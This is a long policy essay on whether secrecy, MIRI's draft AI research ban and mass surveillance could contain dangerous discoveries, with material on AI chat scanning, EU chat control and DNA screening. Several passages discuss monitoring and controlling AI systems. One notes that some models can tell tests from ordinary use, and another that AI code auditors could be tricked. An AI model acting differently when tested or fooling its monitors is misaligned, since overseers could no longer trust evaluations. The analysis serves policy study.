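Even lawful secrecy only delays a discovery if somebody else can make it independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Such lists show that independent rediscovery is common, but they leave out discoveries that nobody repeated and cannot show how long a secret is likely to last. Cases in which one side kept quiet are more useful:

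| Discovery | Made in secret | Made again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite ash absorbs too few neutrons | Fermi, January 1941 | Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 2 weeks |
| A reactor can make a new element that undergoes fission | Turner, May 1940 | Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, July 1940 | 2 months |
| A workable hydrogen bomb design | Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, spring 1951 | Andrei Sakharov and colleagues, early 1954 | 3 years |
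| The encryption method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| The general idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |

The hydrogen bomb is the most informative case because the United States guarded the design so closely. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb did not give Soviet physicists a workable design. They spent years on an approach that the Americans had also found to be a dead end, and seem to have learned nothing useful about the design from the first big American test, but they eventually found one that worked. Their rediscovery was not fully independent, because Fuchs had passed on one of the ideas it depended on, though nobody on either side understood its importance at the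 time.

Ellis and Cocks worked for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. GCHQ did not acknowledge their work until 1997. It kept the secret very well, but this made almost no difference because by then people all over the world were using the American versions.

Secrets last much longer against people with fewer resources. The hydrogen bomb design that Soviet physicists found in three years took 28 to reach a magazine. The Nth Country Experiment showed that three young physicists with a library could work out the basic design of a fission bomb by 1966, but that was more than 20 years after Los Alamos had done so. If the danger comes from small groups, a delay of decades is valuable. However, both secrets eventually came out while governments were still trying to keep them.

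These examples are a biased sample, because nobody can list the secrets that have held, and some may have held for 70 years. But a rival who rediscovers a secret will often keep quiet, so some secrets that seem safe probably aren't.

How long a secret lasts depends as much on how many groups are looking for it as on how well it is guarded. Suppose that each capable group has a 20 percent chance of rediscovering a secret in any year, independently of the others. With one such group, the secret has a 51 percent (0.8³) chance of lasting three years. With five groups, the chance is less than 4 percent (0.8¹⁵). Many companies and universities now work on the same problems in AI and read the same papers, so an important insight would probably stay secret for months or a few years, closer to the wartime cases than to the hydrogen bomb. AI systems that did research would add more searchers.

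Secrecy has therefore delayed the spread of ideas but has rarely contained one for good. A three-year delay would help if governments used it to prepare a vaccine or repair vulnerable software. In the easy-nukes story there is no defence to prepare, so the secret would have to be kept indefinitely. Somebody would then have to stop anyone who made the same discovery independently, and that person would have signed no secrecy agreement and might never have heard of the first discoverer.

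## Enforcing a ban on AI research

A ban on research, unlike a secrecy agreement, would also bind people who rediscover an idea independently. For AI, the most detailed plan for such a ban is the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The 16-chip limit in the Grok 4 calculation comes from this draft. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft therefore describes a gradual path that begins with the United States and China each tracking chips and research domestically.

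The draft relies mainly on controlling chips. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires official approval for runs of more than 10²². Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that chip controls would not last without it. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a job that takes 16 chips today will take less than one chip in three years (16/27 is about 0.6). Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible.

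### What the draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways of training powerful models outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
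- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

A new international body would apply these definitions. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and prevent "prohibited" research. The division could revise the boundaries as the field changed, and the body's director-general could do so immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

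The same body would keep a list of approved training techniques. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on the list, and would have to agree in writing before the run began.

The list of permitted ideas may be the cleverest part of the draft because it gives away very little, whereas a list of forbidden ideas would show rivals where to look. Inspectors also would not need to judge whether a new method is dangerous, which experts would probably have failed to do with the transformer. They would have reason to stop any run that used an unfamiliar method and ask where the method came from. The drawback is that harmless improvements would have to wait for approval too.

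### A broad ban and a narrower one

An earlier, much broader version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under its *Article VIII*, restricted research includes any improvement in the methods behind leading models that makes AI more capable or efficient. It also includes all research into "paradigms beyond machine learning", which, read literally, would cover a student's work on a rule-based chess program.

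The reason for going so far is that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards other approaches, including some that need fewer chips and would be harder to monitor. To address this, the November text also restricts work in other paradigms, but only if it would materially advance superintelligence. It is also less intrusive. *Article IX* of the book version proposes monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of some researchers, while the November text mentions only their employment.

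The narrower ban is easier to defend but harder to apply, because much progress comes in small steps. Five separate improvements of 25 percent, none of them dramatic, together make training about three times as efficient (1.25⁵ is about 3.05). Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested were also modest. Scher and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they write in their notes that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is close to the book version again. A ban narrow enough to leave most of computer science alone would probably allow much of the progress it is meant to stop.

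### Teaching, publishing and reporting

Under the draft, member states would promise not to assist, encourage or share prohibited research. This would rule out funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, providing controlled tools or chips for it, and helping people collaborate on it. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project between countries. If a company in one country employed a researcher in another who used chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

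These duties fall on governments, which would have to impose them on universities and publishers through national law. In the United States, a law that blocked publication would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Under Article IX, each state would also need an agency that stays in contact with researchers in related fields, explains the rules and punishes violations. The draft leaves the punishments to each state, though a footnote raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. International inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

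Somebody who made a prohibited discovery by accident would report it through a secure national channel, which would pass it to the Research Controls division. This recreates the reviewer's dilemma on a larger scale. With representatives from 100 countries and the same 1 percent risk per reader, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent. Some representatives would also work for governments that could use the idea. The division could reduce this risk by circulating only a vague description, but its members would then find it hard to decide what to prohibit.

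Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for helping researchers who lose their work to the ban. The center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to think that such payments had sometimes kept dangerous teams together.

### How many people to watch

The number of people that inspectors would have to watch depends on who could make a dangerous discovery. The lowest of several estimates collected by Scher and colleagues comes from David Luan, then head of an AI research lab at Amazon, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computation to develop a leading model. To estimate the number of company staff, Scher and colleagues added up the 2,708 contributors named in six developers' reports and rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies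 that name nobody.

The table shows what an interview programme would take if everyone in a group had two half-day interviews a year and each interviewer worked 220 days a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to develop a leading model | Under 150 | 1 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 23 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | About 320 |
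| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | About 4,500 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | About 45,000 for every 10 million |

Interviewing the first three groups would be cheap by the standards of arms control. But Luan was describing people who can manage an enormous training project, and finding a new algorithm takes different skills. A good idea could come from a doctoral student unknown to any company. Watching the smaller groups makes sense if dangerous AI still takes a large project, but an insight that anyone could use on a few chips might come from any of the millions of people in the last row.

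### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether people are obeying a ban. The table groups them by what inspectors would observe.

| What inspectors observe | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones |
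| Organizations | Search warrants and inspections; resident auditors; AI review of code; monitoring software on work devices; secured workplaces; compliance statements signed by several employees; advance registration of research plans; records on request |
| Chips | Use of chip-design software; chip manufacture; new methods in training runs; training data; the content of AI use; signs of forbidden experiments; whether chips run only approved models |
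| Published work and finished models | Review before publication; tests for unexplained gains in capability |
| Nothing directly, because the aim is prevention | Warnings from national leaders; education of researchers; stopping the development of AI that can do AI research; stopping its spread; securing existing algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against hidden projects. Whistleblowers can reveal work that leaves almost no physical trace, and governments have experience encouraging them. A US programme for reporting financial crimes offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But whistleblowing works much better against large groups. If each member of a secret project has an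 independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, a team of three has a 6 percent chance, and a person working alone has no colleagues who could report them.

Lie detection is much weaker. The CIA and NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a far better test, with a false positive rate of only 1 percent, would wrongly flag about 700 of the 70,000 people who go to conferences. Scher suggests using such weak signals only to prompt further investigation.

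Inspectors could look for hidden research indirectly by testing finished models. If the ban covers both additional computation and better algorithms, a sudden improvement in a model's performance suggests that someone has violated it. However, inspectors would need access to the model, and researchers cannot predict precisely how well a model should perform. Some recent models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes the results harder to trust.

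### Forty-two minutes

Chips are the only part of AI research with much of a physical presence, but many experiments need very few of them. Scher and colleagues calculate that the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored, with 16 H100s, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, optimistically assuming that it reaches half its maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic. Barnett's figure for all the experiments in the transformer paper is only 0.4 percent of that number of operations, so the cluster would finish them in about 42 minutes at the same rate.

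Even if failed experiments multiplied the total by 100, the work would take 70 hours and use less than half of the 10²² operations that require approval. Chip monitoring under this agreement could not have revealed the discovery of the transformer.

A limit below 16 chips would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly for this reason and partly because 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would not affect hobbyists. The book gives eight chips as a clearly safe limit, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about that size in the world.

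This gap is tolerable as long as a dangerous model requires a large cluster. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, so a researcher with 16 chips could discover something as important as the transformer without knowing it. To test the idea at scale, the researcher would need a monitored cluster, where inspectors would notice a method that was not on the approved list. The agreement is therefore better at stopping people from using a discovery than from making one.

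If an insight made 16 chips enough, chip controls would no longer help, and the research ban alone would have to stop people who need almost no equipment. Unfortunately, this is also the kind of insight that most resembles easy nukes.

### A company, a state and an academic

Scher tests his mechanisms against three kinds of violator: an established AI company, a secret state project and a rogue academic with few resources.

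**The company** is the easiest to monitor. Inspectors know where it is, it generally obeys the law, and it would want permission to keep selling its existing models. Resident auditors could work in its offices, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it into approving a forbidden experiment. Even so, a large company would struggle to hide a research programme from auditors, software and its own employees at once. Its investors would have little reason to pay for research that it could never legally use.

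**A secret state project** is a much harder case because the government can protect it from police and reporters, and may have data centres that inspectors do not know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but no country has ever done so. The AI draft requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed by consensus. This seems to let the United States or China, the two states best able to run a secret project, veto an inspection of its own laboratory. In the book version, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, which would remove the veto but might make both countries less willing to join.

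Each country could still use its own spies and satellites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that few people can advance the field, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Flerov's method of looking for gaps in the journals would not work, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too. Records of where researchers work could help reveal a secret project, unless the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Barnett also points out that a state that obeyed the ban would have trouble proving it if it kept foreigners out of its classified programmes. Rivals who could not rule out a secret project might start one of their own.

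**The rogue academic** has fewer resources than the other two but leaves fewer traces. Scher expects such people to make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if they make any. Some might publish for ideological reasons, which would make them easy to identify but also spread the idea. Auditors and company records are useless against somebody who works at home, and interviews help only if the person is already on a list.

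A ban would have to rely mainly on deterrence. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into leading AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a 500-fold gain in efficiency that takes 5.7 years at 3-fold a year would take 57 years with a tenth of the effort. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 15 years with the same reduction. This assumption probably overstates the delay, since the people who carried on might be unusually able or have state backing. Even so, a ban could delay progress by many years without catching everyone, provided that research still depends on human effort.

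### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Today, a secret project needs both experts and chips. If an AI system could replace the experts, the project would need only chips, and it would have no human researchers who might report it. Interviews, whistleblowers and employment records would lose most of their value.

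The draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still described it as technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Its sufficiency was already doubtful, because in most of Anthropic's comparisons, the company's Mythos Preview had made better research choices than people.

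Governments could try to stop anyone from developing a model that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score poorly on tests of research ability. But no test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. If a dangerous model already exists, deleting it may not reassure anyone, because even a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it. The weights of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during training.

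The alternative is to monitor how people use AI models. One approach is to let chips run only models that inspectors have approved, using technology like the copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record. Another is to have software check all of a model's inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research. Companies already do this to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Scher thinks they could easily check for AI research too, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that they were checking everything. Either approach would have to cover nearly all the relevant chips, because running a model takes so few chips.

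Monitoring AI systems for forbidden research has one legal and moral advantage over monitoring scientists, because people object to it less. The advantage is limited, since AI systems get their instructions from people. Monitoring software would have to read users' questions as well as the model's answers, and most of those users would have nothing to do with AI research.

Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge similar risks in the draft's centralization of chips and tracking of researchers. They answer that racing ahead is worse, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That argument is persuasive only if the ban would prevent superintelligence. Even if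 the ban failed, a government could misuse records of what people ask an AI model.

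## Monitoring private communication

A researcher who works at home and never publishes would escape most of the checks in the draft AI agreement. A government would have to look at private records to catch such a person before anyone uses the discovery. These records usually exist because people who work on an idea look things up, write notes and ask for help.

### Traces of an unpublished idea

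| Trace | Who can read it now | What they mostly look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email and messages | The company that runs the service; police with legal authority | Spam, malicious software, images of child abuse |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Only the sender and the recipient, though the service may know who wrote to whom | Nothing in the content |
| Paper notebooks | Anyone who searches the home | Evidence of a crime that police already suspect |
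| Files in online storage | Usually the storage company; police with legal authority | Known images of child abuse |
| Search queries | The search company; police with legal authority | Interests that advertisers pay for; links to a known crime |
| Conversations with AI systems | The AI company, unless the model runs on the user's own computer | Threats, weapons, child abuse, self-harm |

Most of this monitoring detects material that somebody has already identified. Companies find images of child abuse mainly by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and comparing it with the hashes of known images. The method would suit a leaked weapon blueprint because people can run the scan with only the hash, without seeing the blueprint. It would miss a description of the same weapon in other words, and it can't find new ideas. Finding those requires software that classifies text by its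 meaning, and nobody can train that software on discoveries that haven't been made yet.

Search records have a similar limit. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, police obtained a list from Google of accounts that had searched for the address. This was possible because they knew which query to ask about, but nobody knows in advance which queries will lead to a discovery.

Conversations with AI systems reveal the most, because people use them to work through unfinished ideas. In autumn 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman over threats she had typed to Anthropic's model Claude. She described the conversation as a "diary", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. Anthropic's software was checking the conversation for threats, whereas someone would have had to search her home to find a paper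 diary.

### What AI companies report

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it scanned ChatGPT conversations and might tell the police about threats to other people. It was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process in more detail:

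1. Software flags a conversation. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about the content, hashes and lists of blocked terms.
2. Trained staff read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators examine a small number of cases more closely. The company notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

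Anthropic also uses software and then human reviewers, but it publishes less about how they decide. In the essay *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

OpenAI's reports to law enforcement have risen steeply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the company's usual total at about 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of over 800 a year (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, so outsiders cannot tell how often it was right to report someone.

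The known cases include both missed threats and false alarms. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* recounts that about a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police, but managers decided that the messages fell below the threshold and only suspended the account. In February 2026 the same user became the suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge that killed eight people. The software had worked, but people misjudged what the messages meant.

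In November 2026 a South Korean man, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. The company told the FBI, and Korean police searched his apartment on 2 December. They found no explosives, and he told them he had been swearing as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). By contrast, a Florida man pleaded guilty to making written threats after OpenAI reported him for writing about killing his former girlfriend.

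Police can also request the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in 62 of them. The number of requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

These rules are designed to catch people who intend violence. OpenAI may also ban users who try to develop weapons. But a scientist who discovers something dangerous while trying to cure a disease or speed up a program threatens nobody, so the company has no reason to call the police. To detect such discoveries, it would have to report people for what they understand, regardless of what they intend to do with it.

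### Scanning encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. A government that wants to scan such messages can weaken the encryption or use client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks messages before the app encrypts them. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on its customers' devices, but it dropped the plan the next year after security researchers and privacy groups objected. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require messaging services to look for child abuse material, but ministers said at the time that Ofcom would not use the power on encrypted messages until scanning them was technically feasible.

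The longest dispute is in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order a service to scan messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse. Critics call it "Chat Control". The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

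A temporary law from 2021 let companies scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed in April 2026, and the member states restored it on 23 July until April 2028, with 25 in favour, one against and one abstaining, according to tportal's *Kontrola chata*. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. It also excludes messages that an app is about to encrypt, so it does not cover client-side scanning, as Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes. Companies must have a person confirm a suspicion before reporting it, mainly when the software has found unfamiliar material or possible grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse them. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* notes that this requirement does not apply to every match, contrary to a common claim.

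The permanent law remains unsettled. Negotiators disagree about whether services may voluntarily scan everybody or must scan only suspects, according to leaked documents reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). By 1 December the negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, but they had not decided whether scanning could cover new images and grooming, or whether it would need a judge's approval, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

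Scanning messages for child abuse is far easier than scanning them for dangerous research, because nearly everyone agrees that child abuse is a crime and companies already have hashes of many of the images. If European governments will not scan encrypted messages even for child abuse, they are unlikely to scan them for ideas that nobody can yet describe.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck called a "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones would record everything the wearer typed, said or saw on a screen, so the authorities would not need to break encryption. Software would interpret the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looked suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station would watch the recording and could question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag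 off only where other sensors covered the area.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output if the cost per person fell to about $140 a year. For 8.2 billion people, this comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the reduction in ordinary crime might more than pay for it. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms would occupy about 780,000 full-time officers, though their wages would be a small part of the budget.

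He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people "guarded and blandly conventional". Building it in advance and leaving it switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also mentions a more limited version in which only people on a special-concern list would wear tags.

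As one safeguard, he suggests sending an anonymous clip of each suspicious event to 100 random citizens and involving the authorities only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. If each citizen independently had a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent person, about 3 percent of innocent clips would reach the authorities. At 10 percent, more than half would. The safeguard is also less suited to clips of someone explaining a dangerous discovery than to clips of someone building a bomb, because it would reveal the discovery to 100 more people.

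The tag is much better suited to catching people preparing an attack than to catching ideas. It might have detected Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction once he wrote it down or told somebody, but only if its software could evaluate nuclear physics better than Rutherford could.

### One real alarm in a thousand

Even excellent software raises mostly false alarms when its targets are very rare. Suppose a government screens 10 million people, of whom 10 are dangerous. The software detects 99 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It raises about 10 true alarms (10 × 0.99) and about 10,000 false ones (10 million × 0.001). Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, although the software classifies about 99.9 percent of people correctly.

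Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had already destroyed a few great cities, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Arresting everyone this software flagged would jail about 1,000 innocent people for every real plotter.

Screening only 5,000 people, roughly the technical staff of the leading AI companies, cuts the number of false alarms to about five. Whether the remaining alarms are worth much depends on how many of the dangerous people are in the group:

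| Group | Dangerous people in it | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people | 10 | 9.9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 people, including all ten | 10 | 9.9 | 5 | 2 in 3 |
| 5,000 people, including one of the ten | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 5,000 people chosen at random | 0.005 on average | 0.005 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |

Narrow screening therefore works well only if the government already knows where to look, and it would not know this if a student anywhere could have the idea.

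When software screens 10 million people, a second stage of review has to clear nearly all of the 10,000 innocent people it flags. Suppose that investigators examine every alarm and keep 90 percent of the real ones, or about nine people. For half of the remaining suspects to be dangerous, the investigators can wrongly keep only nine innocent people. For nine in ten to be dangerous, they can wrongly keep only one. At two hours per case, 11 or 12 people could complete the review in a year. Accuracy is a greater difficulty than labour, especially if the reviewers see only the message that triggered the alarm, since they may misread the same angry joke too. Home visits would give them new evidence but would send the police to thousands of innocent people.

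The calculation also assumes that the software checks each person once. If it checked everyone daily, with the same error rate and independent mistakes, it would wrongly flag about 31 percent of innocent people, or some three million, within a year. Even rare behaviour involves many people when an AI system is popular. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

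All of these figures overstate how well a system would detect dangerous ideas. Engineers can measure a detection rate only by testing software on known cases, and there are no known cases of a discovery that has yet to happen. A government therefore could not know whether its software caught 99 percent of dangerous discoveries or none.

### What people stopped looking up

Monitoring also affects people the software never flags. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful reading or speech because they fear being watched. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that showed the agency was collecting internet data on an enormous scale. Most people learned of this suddenly, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after the news.

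In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects between January 2012 and August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Visits fell by about 20 to 30 percent after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, depending on how he measured the change. They had been trending upward before the disclosures and trended downward afterward. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable drop.

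In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 Google search terms by how likely each was to get the user into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. In an early version covering 11 countries, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest. Outside the United States, people also searched less for some personally sensitive terms.

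Both studies have weaknesses. Neither had a comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, because everyone heard it at once. Fighting in Gaza and the Boston Marathon bombing had increased interest in terrorism in the months before June 2013, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Penney partly addressed this by repeating the analysis without the article on Hamas. His data left out readers on mobile phones, whose growing numbers could explain a gradual decline but hardly a sudden one. Google's scale measures relative interest rather than the number of searches, and some people may have moved to a more private search engine without changing what they looked up.

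Together, the two results make it likely that some people avoided sensitive subjects, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Terrorists are so rare that nearly all of these people must have been harmless. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI chat. Such a study could compare chats from before and after OpenAI's disclosure of August 2025, but only the company has the records, and rapid growth in the number of users might hide a decline in sensitive questions.

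### Reading without a human reader

Some defenders of surveillance answer that people have little to fear if only software reads their messages. The American judge Richard Posner argued this in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a 2005 newspaper article, reasoning that a computer is not a sentient being. The argument has some merit. Spam filters have scanned people's email for decades, and few users mind. Staff with access to private messages can gossip, leak or blackmail, and software that immediately discards everything innocent gives them much less to misuse.

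But an alarm prevents nothing unless a person sees it or the system acts on its own, and automatic punishment would be indefensible when only one alarm in 1,000 is real. Somebody therefore has to read the messages of the 10,000 innocent people whom the software flags. No human reads the messages of the other 9.99 million, which is a real benefit, but they cannot know in advance that they will not be flagged. The 2013 studies suggest that this uncertainty is enough to change behaviour. Few Wikipedia readers are likely to have thought that an analyst was personally following their visits, yet many seem to have stayed away.

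Whoever controls the software can also change its target without users noticing. A list of hashes could include the hash of a protest leaflet as easily as that of an illegal image. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, and it works best when outsiders can check what the software searches for.

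Automated reading therefore removes much of the harm when it searches for a fixed list of known files that independent inspectors can examine. A search for dangerous ideas would have to be much broader, and publishing a precise description of what it looks for would create an attention hazard. Users would have to accept secret software screening their unfinished thoughts, and the lack of a human reader would do little to reassure them.

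## Less intrusive ways to prevent the same harm

Searching everybody's private messages for ideas is so drastic that a government should first rule out milder measures. The fourth premise of the case for monitoring is that none of them would be enough. The main alternatives are controlling a physical step, building defences, relying on scientists' own restraint, steering their funding and jobs, and sharing hazardous results only with vetted people.

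### Screening DNA orders

Someone who knows a virus's genetic sequence but has no sample usually has to buy DNA, and officials can control that purchase even when the sequence is public. The supplier's software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers learn something about a laboratory's work from its orders, so screening is to some extent a form of research monitoring. But it covers only DNA purchases, which most people never make.

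The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A White House framework of April 2024, described on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page, made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main rules:

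- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.
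- Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

Screening software has improved under testing. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous, and the software's makers shipped fixes before the study appeared. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four of the repaired programs on fragments of such proteins. Two detected them reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. The software still works mainly by comparison with known dangers.

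The rules have larger gaps than the software. They do not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, and suppliers that serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. Experts also complain that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use and that NIST may not get enough money to do its part, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

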